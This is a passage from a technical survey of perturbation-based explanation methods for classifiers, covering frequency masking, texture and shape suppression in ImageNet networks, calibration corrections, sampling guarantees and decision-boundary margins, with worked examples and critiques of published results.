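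On real recordings, the better way to mask frequencies depended on the task. For spoken digits, Brüsch and colleagues got better results by masking frequencies within short stretches of time than across the whole recording, which makes sense because a spoken "nine" is a sequence of sounds. For the speaker's gender, which the pitch of the voice largely reveals, masking frequencies across the whole recording worked slightly better. They know of no method for choosing between the two and leave the choice to people who understand the data. FreqRISE needed 10,000 variants per recording, compared with about ten for the wristband framework.

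Setting single frequencies to zero can distort a signal, and it removes only frequencies that fit a whole number of cycles into the recording. *FLEXtime* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses filters to split the recording into bands and searches for a small set of bands that preserves the model's answer. It gives each band a weight between zero and one, then adjusts the weights to keep the class score high while penalizing the total weight. Unlike FreqRISE, this method requires access to the model's gradients.

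One test used recordings of human activity from 17 sensor channels. Given only the 10 percent of frequencies that the method ranked highest, the model assigned the correct class an average probability of 0.854, compared with 0.836 when FreqRISE ranked the frequencies and 0.245 when they were chosen at random. The difference between the two methods is too small to matter on this test, but it was larger on brain recordings of sleep, at 0.746 against 0.638.

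The explanations for the sleep recordings can also be compared with medical knowledge. For one stage of light sleep, the explanation peaked near 13 hertz, which matches the bursts of 12 to 14 hertz that doctors use to recognize that stage. For wakefulness, the explanation lacked the expected peak between 8 and 13 hertz. The researchers suggest that the electrode, at the front of the head, picks up those waves poorly. If so, the explanation described the model correctly even though it differed from medical knowledge.

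Other methods differ in how they remove a frequency band and how they measure the effect. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI for Machine Anomalous Sound* (2026) describes zeroing bands 1,600 hertz wide, one at a time, in recordings of machines. For models that cannot handle an empty band, *timeXplain* (2020) proposes filling it with the same band from another real recording. This keeps the spectrum full, but the decision may then flip because of what the other recording added.

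*What Did the MLLM Hear?* (2026) gives a band a relevance score of zero unless removing it lowers the probability of the answer. Suppose removing road vibration raised the probability of "walking" from 0.5 to 0.7. The band would score zero, even though the model had used it as evidence against walking.

### Removing color, texture and shape from photographs

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful study of whether such transformations work as intended. It uses two transformations for each of three features.

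Grayscale conversion and channel shuffle, which swaps the red, green and blue values, test color. Gaussian blur and a bilateral filter test texture. Gaussian blur smooths everything equally, while the bilateral filter smooths surfaces but is designed to preserve strong edges. Patch Shuffle and Patch Rotation test shape. Both cut the picture into a grid of square patches. Patch Shuffle moves the patches to random positions, and Patch Rotation rotates each one in place. If two transformations with different side effects give the same result, those side effects are less likely to explain it.

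#### Measuring what a transformation removes

Burgert and colleagues then measured the changes on 800 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labeled pictures. Two measures track texture. Local variance is how much brightness varies within small windows, and high-frequency energy is the share of the picture's power in fine detail. Two others track shape by comparing the strength and direction of edges before and after the transformation. The averages below are relative to the original picture, which scores 1.

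| Transformation | Texture remaining | Shape remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.521 | 0.796 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.349 | 0.662 |
| Median filter | 0.357 | 0.506 |
| Box blur | 0.193 | 0.363 |
| Patch Shuffle, 6 by 6 grid | 1.000 | 0.176 |
| Patch Rotation, 6 by 6 grid | 1.000 | 0.293 |

The bilateral filter offered the best compromise, since box blur removed more texture but also almost two thirds of the shape. The filter still left about half of the measured texture, while Patch Shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The damage from the two is therefore not directly comparable, because Patch Shuffle removed a larger share of the shape than the filter did of the texture.

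The scores of 1.000 are also limited evidence, because the texture measures cannot exceed 1 and so would miss any fine detail that the seams between patches add. No measure covers the color transformations, and the four in use could not detect a change of hue because they work on grayscale pictures.

#### People and networks without the same feature

For the main experiment, Burgert and colleagues selected 50 photographs in each of 16 everyday categories, most of which a standard network already classified with high confidence. Twenty people saw each photograph once for a fifth of a second, either unaltered or with one feature suppressed. They picked a category from an alphabetical grid of names or chose "not clear". The networks classified the same pictures.

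A 3 by 3 shuffle suppressed global shape (the overall outline), and a 6 by 6 shuffle suppressed local shape (the form of parts such as an ear or a wheel). The bilateral filter suppressed texture, and grayscale suppressed color. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy kept in each case.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Color suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
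| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

With standard training, the widely used convolutional network ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy when the filter suppressed texture and 83 percent without global shape, but only 28 percent without local shape. People also did worst without local shape, but they kept 76 percent of their accuracy.

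The same network with modern training kept 62 percent, so its design alone cannot explain the weakness. Training does not explain everything either, because EfficientNet, a later design, did even worse than the standard ResNet-50. CLIP, trained on 400 million pictures paired with text, came closest to people on shape and texture.

#### How much of the damage came from the seams

Shuffling a picture removes its local shapes and adds a grid of artificial edges. To separate the two effects, Burgert and colleagues copied only the grid lines from a shuffled picture onto the original. This control adds the edges while leaving the local shapes almost entirely intact.

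On an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.540 with the lines alone and 0.069 with the full shuffle. The researchers correctly conclude that seams do not account for the whole result. But the lines alone caused about half of the fall, so a flip under Patch Shuffle is weak evidence about shape for this network. ConvNeXtV2 scored 0.911 with the lines and 0.347 with the shuffle, so most of its loss came from the broken shapes. The control used grids of 2, 4 and 8, so the share due to seams is unknown for the 6 by 6 grid in the main experiment.

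A similar control for the wristband could add the two jumps that blanking creates but keep the readings between them. This would show whether the jumps alone are enough to change the prediction from "walking" to "standing".

### The dispute over texture

The study was a response to an experiment by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, published in 2019. They made pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People nearly always answered "cat", while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tended to answer "elephant". Many researchers concluded that these networks are biased toward texture.

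Burgert and colleagues object to how the pictures were made and how people answered. The texture cue included color and pieces of outline, so an answer of "elephant" could have come from those instead of texture. The cue covered the background as well as the object, so it filled more of the picture than the shape cue did. People answered by clicking icons that showed silhouettes, which may have biased them toward choosing by shape.

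They also argue that testing a network on conflicting cues measures the wrong thing. Such a test shows which cue determines the answer when two cues indicate different classes, whereas reliance concerns what happens when one is missing. A network might classify by texture when the cues conflict and still recognize an ordinary cat from its outline after the fur has been smoothed away. The new results are good evidence that the standard ResNet-50 can do without much of the texture in ordinary photographs, but they do not show that it would classify by shape in a fair conflict, so the paper's title somewhat overstates the result.

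Suppressing local shape did more harm than suppressing texture for 88 percent of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Exceptions included zebra, spider's web and corn, whose surfaces are unusually distinctive.

The features a classifier depends on vary with the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained the same network on medical images and on aerial images. The medical models depended more on color, which matters in stained tissue and skin lesions, and the aerial models depended more on texture, which distinguishes fields from housing. A transformation that is harmless for one kind of image can therefore remove the main evidence in another.

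By the paper's own account, shape, texture and color overlap, so suppressing one always leaves some of it behind and damages the others. Filters and shuffles may also create artifacts of their own. Some networks may have coped well because their training included similar alterations. The modern ResNet-50 recipe, for example, used CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another. Finally, people who see a picture for a fifth of a second and choose among 16 names may not behave as they would in daily life.

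### Changing a concept instead of a property

Texture and color are properties of a whole picture, but the suspected feature is often one thing in it, such as the grass behind a dog. An earlier study, *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021), tested such features automatically. One network found the pixels in each photograph that showed a given concept, such as a tree, and another repainted them in a new style, such as snow, wood or graffiti. The researchers then measured how far accuracy fell for each class.

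Changing the grass reduced the VGG16 network's accuracy on pictures of croquet balls by 25 percent but did not affect its accuracy on collies. Changing the trees reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on three-toed sloths by more than 30 percent, but VGG16's by less than 5 percent. Both networks had learned from the same photographs, so a strong association between sloths and trees in the data does not determine how much a model relies on it.

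Repainting the tree leaves its outline in place, so a fall in accuracy shows that the model relied on the tree's usual appearance or that the new style misled it. Turning plants floral hurt damselfly recognition 15 percent more than turning them snowy did, and graffiti generally did more harm than wood. If only the loss of the original appearance mattered, all styles would do about equal harm. Santurkar and colleagues used 14 styles and also reported averages across them, which is safer than relying on one.

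Another way to test a suspected feature is to add it to the input. *MODELDIFF* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) compares two kinds of model, trained on the same data in different ways. It first finds groups of pictures for which the two kinds depend on different training examples. A person then looks through a group, guesses what the pictures have in common and designs a transformation that adds that feature to other pictures.

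One group consisted of spiders on webs. Laying a web pattern over random pictures at 30 percent opacity raised average confidence in "spider" by 11 percent for models trained with ordinary augmentation (here, crops and mirror images) and by 1 percent for models trained without it. In another comparison, a small yellow square raised confidence in "landbird" by 12 percent for models trained from scratch but lowered it for models first trained on ImageNet.

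Adding a web shows that webs push the model toward "spider", but not that the model needs one, since it may recognize a spider on a bare wall just as easily. Removing the web tests whether the model needs it. A feature that passes both tests has much stronger support than one that passes only one.

Shah and colleagues accept a transformation as informative only if its feature occurs naturally in the data and means something to a person. Without this condition, almost any two models would seem to use different features, because someone could compute an invisible change to the pixels that flips one model's answer but not the other's and matches nothing a person could name.

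## Measuring the response by label, score or internal features

Removing a feature that the model relies on may leave the label unchanged. In the first wristband example, the score for cycling fell from 0.60 to 0.48 but the label stayed the same, so recording only labels would miss the response. Recording the class scores, or the internal features from which the network computes them, captures more.

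### What each measure detects and misses

The predicted class is the easiest response to understand, requires the least access to the model, and is what the user receives. However, it shows no change unless the transformed input crosses the decision boundary.

The class score records smaller responses. Valois, Niinuma and Fukui (2023), in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*, define the responsibility of a blanked region as the relative fall in the score,

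r = 1 − p(x′) / p(x),

where p(x) is the score of the explained class for the original and p(x′) is its score for the variant. If the score for walking falls from 0.90 to 0.52, r is 0.42.

The third measure uses the feature vector, the list of numbers that a network passes to its final classification layer. If v(x) is this vector and ‖v‖ is its length, the relative movement is

r = ‖v(x) − v(x′)‖ / ‖v(x)‖.

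The invented results below come from two walking windows, A and B.

| Window and blanked second | Score for walking | Label | Fall in score | Movement of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, second 2 | 0.90 to 0.89 | unchanged | 1% | 4% |
| A, second 5 | 0.90 to 0.52 | unchanged | 42% | 38% |
| A, second 8 | 0.90 to 0.89 | unchanged | 1% | 41% |
| B, second 2 | 0.51 to 0.48 | standing | 6% | 5% |

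The label flips only in window B, where the model barely responds. Blanking second five of window A causes a much larger response, which changes the scores but not the label. Blanking second eight also moves the feature vector a long way, although the score for walking hardly changes.

Scores can hide large changes too, because they flatten out near zero and one. With two classes, a network usually computes the score as 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is the difference between two raw outputs called logits. If z falls from 8 to 4, the score falls only from 0.9997 to 0.982, but if z then falls from 4 to 0, the score falls to 0.5. The evidence shrinks by the same amount each time, but the second fall in the score is 27 times as large. Comparing logits avoids this problem when they are available.

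Feature vectors have the opposite weakness, since they can change even when the transformation has no effect on the decision. Suppose the wristband model has three classes, 128 features and a linear final layer. The scores depend only on the differences between the three logits, which are determined by at most two independent combinations of the features. The vector can therefore move in at least 126 independent directions without changing any score.

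### Comparing sets of feature vectors with OSA-DAS

Valois and colleagues based their explanation method, OSA-DAS, on feature vectors. Because occluded images can differ from the training data, the method combines occlusion with the kinds of data augmentation used to train most modern image classifiers.

A change of color affects the whole picture, so on its own it can't show which region mattered. OSA-DAS therefore applies the same alterations to the picture with and without a blanked square, and compares the two sets of results:

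1. Make 32 altered copies of the picture, each with one randomly chosen change such as a rotation or a color shift. Run the network on them and scale each feature vector to length one.
2. Fit a subspace to these vectors, meaning a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through the origin. Principal component analysis, applied without first subtracting the average, finds the main directions. These directions form the columns of a matrix V.
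3. Blank a square of 64 by 64 pixels in the original picture. Make 32 altered copies of the result and fit a second subspace, with matrix V_M.
4. Find the canonical angles between the subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest one left among directions perpendicular to those already used. The cosines of the angles are the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on of the matrix VᵀV_M.
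5. Compute the responsibility of the blanked square from the first n angles: r(M) = 1 − (σ₁² + … + σₙ²).
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for many squares. Add each r(M) to the pixels that its square covered, then divide the map by its total to get the heatmap.

The formula in step 5 is given as printed, but it lacks a normalization. Its value is guaranteed to lie between zero and one only when n is 1. For example, if two planes in three-dimensional space meet at 60 degrees, they share a line, so their first canonical angle is zero and the second is 60 degrees. The squared cosines are 1 and 0.25, so r is −0.25. For identical planes r is −1, although the distance should be zero. Dividing the sum by n corrects this, giving 0.375 for the planes at 60 degrees and 0 for identical planes.

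*Discriminative Singular Spectrum Classifier with Applications on Bioacoustic Signal Recognition* (2021) averages over the angles instead of summing, which gives a similarity near 1 for closely matching subspaces and near 0 for unrelated ones. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) uses the plain sum but treats it as a count of shared dimensions, which can exceed 1.

The omission could reverse the heatmap. With 32 angles and fairly similar subspaces, every r(M) and the map's total would be negative. Dividing by that total would make the values positive and give the least important regions the highest values. The published heatmaps do not look reversed, so the code probably normalizes the sum somehow.

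#### Results on ImageNet

Valois and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures with ResNet-50 and the vision transformers ViT-B and Swin-V2. They introduced a metric called minimal size, which is the fraction of pixels that must be restored to an empty picture, in order of importance, before every number in the feature vector is within 0.01 of its original value. Lower is better. Huang's test of ExTea was similar but stopped as soon as the original label returned, which is a looser requirement.

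They also used two older metrics based on the class probability. Deletion removes the most important pixels first and measures the area under the falling probability curve, so lower is better. Insertion adds those pixels first, so higher is better.

| Network | Method | Minimal size | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Plain occlusion | 0.255 | 0.278 | 0.456 |
| | OSA-DAS | 0.137 | 0.291 | 0.530 |
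| ViT-B | Plain occlusion | 0.343 | 0.295 | 0.521 |
| | OSA-DAS | 0.346 | 0.311 | 0.507 |
| Swin-V2 | Plain occlusion | 0.155 | 0.410 | 0.670 |
| | OSA-DAS | 0.210 | 0.387 | 0.579 |

On average, OSA-DAS needed 23.1 percent of the pixels and plain occlusion 25.1 percent. The whole advantage comes from ResNet-50, since plain occlusion did better on minimal size for both transformers. OSA-DAS is also only slightly ahead on a combined score (insertion minus deletion, divided by minimal size), at 0.901 to 0.880.

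The choice of metric affects the comparison. Insertion and deletion use class probabilities, as plain occlusion does, which Valois and colleagues point out in defense of their method. But minimal size uses feature vectors, as OSA-DAS does, so the same concern applies equally there. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the squares in plain occlusion. One passage gives the same size as in OSA-DAS, while the appendix gives 32 pixels instead of 64.

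In further tests on ResNet-50, performance fell significantly without the altered copies and broke down when the alterations were too strong. Using more canonical angles helped until about 32, where the gains began to level off. The researchers take this as support for comparing subspaces. However, 32 feature vectors span at most 32 dimensions, so if this test also used 32 copies, angles beyond the 32nd could add no information.

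OSA-DAS requires a lot of computation. With 256 squares, which were enough in the tests, it needs 256 × 32 runs of the network plus 32 for the reference set, or 8,224 in all, close to the roughly 9,200 reported for plain occlusion. It also uses the network's gradients to decide where to put the squares, so it needs more access to the network than a procedure that uses only labels or scores.

### Why score changes depend on calibration

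Most explanation methods measure scores instead of feature vectors, and their results depend on what a score means. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often each class is correct. For example, among all windows with a score of 0.8 for walking, 80 percent should be walking. In symbols,

P(Y = k | f_k(X) = p) = p,

where Y is the true class, f_k(X) is the score for class k, and p is any value from zero to one.

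A model may be calibrated on ordinary inputs but not on variants. For example, blanking second five might lower the score for walking from 0.90 to 0.85, even though only half of the blanked windows that score 0.85 are really walking. The small fall in the score then understates how much information the model lost. If the calibration error differs between variants, it can also change which second appears most important.

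Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, express this effect in a formula. Let S be the features left unchanged and f_S the model's scores when a fixed filling replaces all the others. The predictive power v(S) is the reduction in average loss compared with an input in which every feature is replaced. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the score for the correct class. Then

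v(S) = B + I(f_S; Y) − C(f_S).

I(f_S; Y) is the mutual information, which measures how much the scores reduce uncertainty about the true class. C(f_S) is the calibration error, the mismatch between the scores and the real class frequencies. B is the corresponding mismatch for the fully replaced input.

The formula follows from splitting up the loss. The average loss with features S is H(Y) − I(f_S; Y) + C(f_S), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the class before seeing any input and C(f_S) is the calibration error. The fully replaced input is always the same, so it carries no information and its loss is H(Y) + B. Subtracting the first loss from the second gives v(S). B is the same for every S and does not affect the ranking of feature sets, but C(f_S) can vary and make an informative set look useless.

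#### Correcting the scores

Temperature scaling, a common way to correct miscalibration, divides all the logits by a positive number T before converting them into scores. With two classes and a logit difference of 2, the higher score is 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 2. Engineers usually choose a single T using unaltered inputs with known labels.

Decker and colleagues propose ReCalX, which chooses a separate temperature for each range of blanking, such as 0 to 10 percent or 10 to 20 percent of the features. For each range, they used 200 labeled inputs with ten variants each. They then measured calibration error on at least 5,000 new inputs. The table gives the largest error across blanking levels for ImageNet classifiers, with blanked features set to zero.

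| Network | Uncorrected | One temperature | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

Using a single temperature made the ViT worse, which is good evidence that calibration on ordinary pictures does not carry over to blanked ones. Errors usually grew as more of the picture was blanked, but for ResNet-50 they were largest at low levels of blanking. On tabular data, ReCalX reduced the largest error by 7 to 92 percent.

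Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, because dividing every logit by the same positive number preserves their order. ReCalX therefore leaves the set of label flips unchanged and can change only score-based explanations. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) presents a more flexible correction that can also change the label.

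#### Whether better calibration gives better explanations

ReCalX made explanations more stable. Decker and colleagues made tiny changes to 200 ImageNet pictures and measured how much the explanations changed. ReCalX reduced the average change in all 24 combinations of network, explanation method and filling. For LIME on DenseNet121 with zeros as the filling, the average change fell from 1.174 to 0.952.

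The ReCalX experiments also removed the highest-ranked features from tabular data and retrained the model without them. On an electricity dataset, removing the top three features increased the loss by 33 percent with the ReCalX ranking and by 24 percent with the original ranking. This shows that ReCalX found features that were more useful for the task, but it is weaker evidence that the model being explained relied on them, because the retrained model may use different features.

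An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), compared explanations with the regions that people consider important. For Shapley values on DenseNet, the rank correlation rose from 0.164 to 0.240, and the share of positive importance inside the box around the labeled object rose from 0.362 to 0.382. Both metrics measure plausibility, so a faithful explanation of a network that relies on the background should score badly on them.

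The 2025 papers also give a mathematical bound on the error in a single explanation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared difference from the explanation of a perfectly calibrated model is at most

2C_max + √(8 log(1/δ)),

where C_max is the largest calibration error. At 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and the second term alone is about 4.9. A Shapley value for a class score lies between −1 and 1, so the squared difference between two of them cannot exceed 4. The bound therefore guarantees nothing about Shapley values at that confidence, even with perfect calibration.

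Recalibration also changes the output that the explanation describes. Recalibrating makes sense if the aim is to measure how much information the features give the model about the true class. But if a medical alarm sounds whenever a model's raw score passes 0.9, an explanation of the alarm should use the raw score, however badly calibrated it is.

### How many variants are enough

Choosing the variants at random adds a separate source of error. Suppose someone blanks random stretches of a walking window and the label flips in three of ten variants. The observed flip rate is 30 percent, but another ten variants might give 10 or 50 percent. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95 percent of repeated samples.

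| Flips | Random variants | 95 percent interval for the flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1% to 91% |
| 3 | 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 30 | 100 | 21% to 40% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 27% to 33% |

These are exact binomial intervals. For three flips in ten, the lower limit is the flip rate at which three or more flips would occur 2.5 percent of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would occur 2.5 percent of the time. The interval's width is roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the number of variants, so halving it takes about four times as many variants.

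The first row is close to the situation in OptiHAR, where SegmentOut probably accounts for about three of the ten variants. One flip in three is almost no evidence of how often SegmentOut flips that window. Even zero flips in ten would be weak evidence of stability, because at a true flip rate of 26 percent, all ten variants would still keep the label about 5 percent of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

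Sampling error applies only to claims about the wider pool of variants. If blanking seconds five to six changes "walking" to "standing", a model without internal randomness will give the same result every time, so that result needs no confidence interval. Finding out how often blanking a two-second stretch changes the label requires either trying every such stretch or drawing a random sample.

Scores usually give more information than labels from a small sample. If ten variants all lower the score for walking from 0.95 to between 0.55 and 0.65, no label flips, but the drop in score is clear. The mean score is less certain when scores vary more. If their standard deviation across variants is 0.2, the 95 percent interval for the mean extends about 0.14 either way with ten variants and 0.04 with 100. More variants reduce only this random error, so if the scores are badly calibrated, the average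 of a thousand will be precise but misleading.

### A guarantee for how often the label stays the same

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to explanations that select a set of important features. The procedure blanks everything outside that set, then randomly restores up to r of the blanked features. The stability rate is the probability that restoring these features does not change the label.

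In one picture, the regions selected by LIME were enough on their own for a vision transformer to predict "loggerhead sea turtle", but restoring just three more regions changed the prediction to "coral reef".

To estimate the stability rate, Jin and colleagues draw N random restorations and count how many keep the label. Their first theorem guarantees that the estimate is within ε of the true rate, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

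N ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.1 with 90 percent confidence, both ε and δ are 0.1 and N is 150. Halving the permitted error to 0.05 raises N to 600. The formula does not depend on the number of features or the type of model, because each draw contributes only a yes or a no.

A second theorem covers the case in which all N sampled restorations keep the label. If N ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − ε), then with confidence 1 − δ, at most a fraction ε of all restorations would change the label. When δ and ε are both 0.1, 22 samples are enough.

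The earlier method, from *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023), makes the stricter guarantee that no restoration up to a certain size changes the label. But it covers a smoothed model, which averages predictions over randomly blanked copies of the input, not the original model. If each feature has a 25 percent chance of staying visible in a copy, the guarantee extends to at most two restored features. Stronger smoothing extends it further but lowers accuracy.

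Jin and colleagues tested their method on 2,000 ImageNet pictures. They divided each picture into 196 patches and used the top-ranked quarter as the explanation. For image classifiers, LIME and SHAP gave higher stability rates than gradient-based methods, and all of them beat random selection. The differences were less clear for the language model RoBERTa.

The guarantee covers only the accuracy of the estimated rate under the chosen blanking method. It does not establish that the selected features are the ones the model relies on for the original picture. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the blanking method and on how many features count as important. They also note that the guarantee is statistical, so it does not protect against restorations that someone deliberately picks to change the label.

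The stability rate can be high even when restoring one particular patch always changes the label. With 49 patches selected, 147 remain, and there are 10,879 ways to restore up to two of them. Any particular patch appears in only 147 of those combinations. If the label changed in those 147 cases and no others, the stability rate would still be 98.6 percent, and 22 random draws would miss the patch about three times in four. Restoring each of the 147 unselected patches on its own would always find it.

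## Why some changes cross the decision boundary and others do not

Whether blanking a second of a recording moves the recording across the decision boundary depends on how much the model relies on that second and how far the recording was from the boundary to begin with. These two effects are easy to separate in a linear model, because each reading adds to the score independently of the others.

### When removing a segment flips the label

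Suppose a simplified wristband model chooses only between walking and standing. It multiplies each of the window's n readings by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant b, called the bias:

z = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

The label is "walking" if the total score z is positive and "standing" if it is negative. If the window is cut into segments, segment i contributes cᵢ to the score, the sum of wⱼxⱼ over its readings. Setting that segment to zero leaves a score of z − cᵢ, so a "walking" label flips exactly when cᵢ > z.

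Take a window with three segments that contribute 3, 2 and 1, and two models that differ only in their bias.

| Blanked segment | Score with bias −3.5 | Score with bias 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 6 |
| First (contributes 3) | −0.5, label flips | 3 |
| Second (contributes 2) | 0.5 | 4 |
| Third (contributes 1) | 1.5 | 5 |

The weights are the same, so the first segment adds 3 to the score in both models. Blanking it flips the label in only one of them because the other model's original score is much farther from zero. With bias −3.5, blanking the second and third segments together also lowers the score to −0.5 and flips the label, although blanking either one alone does not.

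Whether the decision flips also depends on the values used to fill the blanked segment. If blanking replaces each reading xⱼ with a value rⱼ other than zero, the score falls by the sum of wⱼ(xⱼ − rⱼ) over the segment. Suppose average readings in the first segment would contribute 1 to the score. Filling the segment with them lowers the score by only 2, to 0.5, so the decision no longer flips.

Fading a segment out gradually gives more information than blanking it at once. With a bias of −3.5, the label flips when 2.5/3, or 83 percent, of the first segment is gone. With a bias of 0, the fade would have to reach 200 percent, so removing the segment cannot flip the label by itself.

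### Distance to the boundary along one direction

The same algebra gives distances. Let u be a direction of length one. Moving the window a distance t along u changes the score by t(w·u), so the score reaches zero at t = −z/(w·u). This distance is shortest when u is parallel to w, because |w·u| then equals ‖w‖, the length of w. The overall margin is therefore

d = |z| / ‖w‖,

and the margin along any other direction is

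|z| / |w·u| = d / |cos θ|,

where θ is the angle between u and w. At 60 degrees the margin is twice the minimum. At 90 degrees no change reaches the boundary, however large it is.

### Why a mask can do more than a lot of noise

Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every reading. The score changes by w·e, where e is the list of noise values. This is a sum of independent normal variables with total variance σ²(w₁² + … + wₙ²), or σ²‖w‖². For a window labeled "walking", the probability of a flip is

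P(w·e < −z) = Φ(−z / (σ‖w‖)) = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The flip probability is 16 percent when d equals σ, 2.3 percent when d is 2σ and 0.1 percent when d is 3σ. It never exceeds 50 percent, because half of all noise moves the window away from the boundary.

This formula does not include the number of readings, n, even though the total length of the noise grows with n and is about σ√n. For a window of 3,000 readings and σ = 0.1, the noise has a length of about 5.5 but typically moves the window only 0.1 toward or away from the boundary. The rest of the noise is spread over the 2,999 directions parallel to the boundary and does not change the score.

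A mask can move a window much further toward the boundary than noise of the same length, because the weights of the masked readings can all have the same sign. Suppose all 3,000 weights are the same size, and a mask sets 100 readings of 1 g to zero, all with positive weights. This change has a length of √100, or 10, and moves the window 100/√3,000, or about 1.8, toward the boundary. Noise of the same length would typically move it only 0.18. If the 100 weights alternated between positive and negative, their effects would cancel and the mask would not move the window closer to the boundary.

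The formula can also be used to calculate the margin from the flip rate. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example for small color pictures made of 3,072 numbers. If noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1 percent of the time, a linear model's boundary is only about 0.23 from the original picture, while a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from it. The wristband's flip rate under jitter therefore mostly measures how close the window is to the boundary.

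### Where the linear picture fails

In a deep network, a segment's contribution depends on the other segments. The network might treat a step in second five as evidence of walking only if another step comes just before it, so blanking either one removes the contribution of both.

Even so, the noise formula works fairly well for some networks. Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which image classifiers had a 1 percent error rate, then searched for the nearest wrongly classified point. For most test pictures, the distance to that point was close to the linear prediction. The largest deviation came from an adversarially trained network, one trained on pictures with small changes designed to fool it. Its boundary was farther away than predicted.

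One of their examples also shows how the prediction can fail. When they added noise to a photograph of a panda, 0.1 percent of the copies were classified as "miniature poodle". If the boundary were linear, that error rate would put it 0.246 away, and a search for that class found an error at 0.189. But a search for any wrong class found an error at only 0.024, as "indri", a kind of lemur. The noise had not revealed this boundary, which was about ten times closer than the predicted one.

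For a linear model in n dimensions, a random direction typically makes an angle with w whose cosine is about 1/√n, so reaching the boundary takes about √n times the margin, or about 55 times for the wristband. If the search can use any direction within a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor falls to about √(n/m). Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that both relationships hold approximately for a curved boundary if it bends little relative to the margin, and their measurements on image networks closely matched both.

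Neither study covers masks, which move the input a long way in one direction. The boundary may bend along the way, or a third class may lie in between. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) adds that steep slopes do not reliably indicate a nearby boundary, because a network's sensitivity can be lowest near the boundary.

Fitting a linear model around the input, as LIME does, has a related weakness when the input lies between several parts of the boundary, because the fit averages those parts instead of describing any one of them. The method in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues, 2020) therefore looks for the boundary first. It draws lines from the input to nearby training examples of the other class, finds where each line crosses the boundary by repeated halving, and fits a linear model around the closest crossing. For images,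 it measures distance in a compressed representation, because a slight shift of an object changes many pixels without changing what people see.

### Whether small margins mark the features a network uses

If a linear model gives a feature a large weight, the margin along that feature is small. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) is the main test of whether this also holds for deep networks. The paper restricts changes to a chosen set of directions and uses a version of DeepFool to find the shortest change that flips the label. DeepFool repeatedly treats the boundary as flat and steps toward it.

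#### Data with one informative direction

Their first test used 10,000 artificial points with 100 dimensions and two classes. One direction separated the classes perfectly, and the other 99 contained only random noise. The researchers rotated the data so that the informative direction did not align with any single input number. They trained a network with ten hidden layers, which reached 100 percent accuracy on new points, and measured its margins. They then did the same with logistic regression, a linear model. The table gives the median margins.

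| Directions allowed | Deep network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| The informative direction | 2.50 | 2.49 |
| All 99 uninformative directions | 12.36 | 38.3 |
| Three random uninformative directions | 102.0 | 192.98 |
| Three random directions from all 100 | 27.90 | 12.08 |

The network's margin was about five times as large in the 99 uninformative directions as in the informative one. The distributions barely came close to each other. In the informative direction, 95 percent of margins were below 3.22, while in the others, 95 percent were above 4.85. (The printed formula puts the two classes 10 units apart, but margins of 2.5 suggest that the real gap was 5.)

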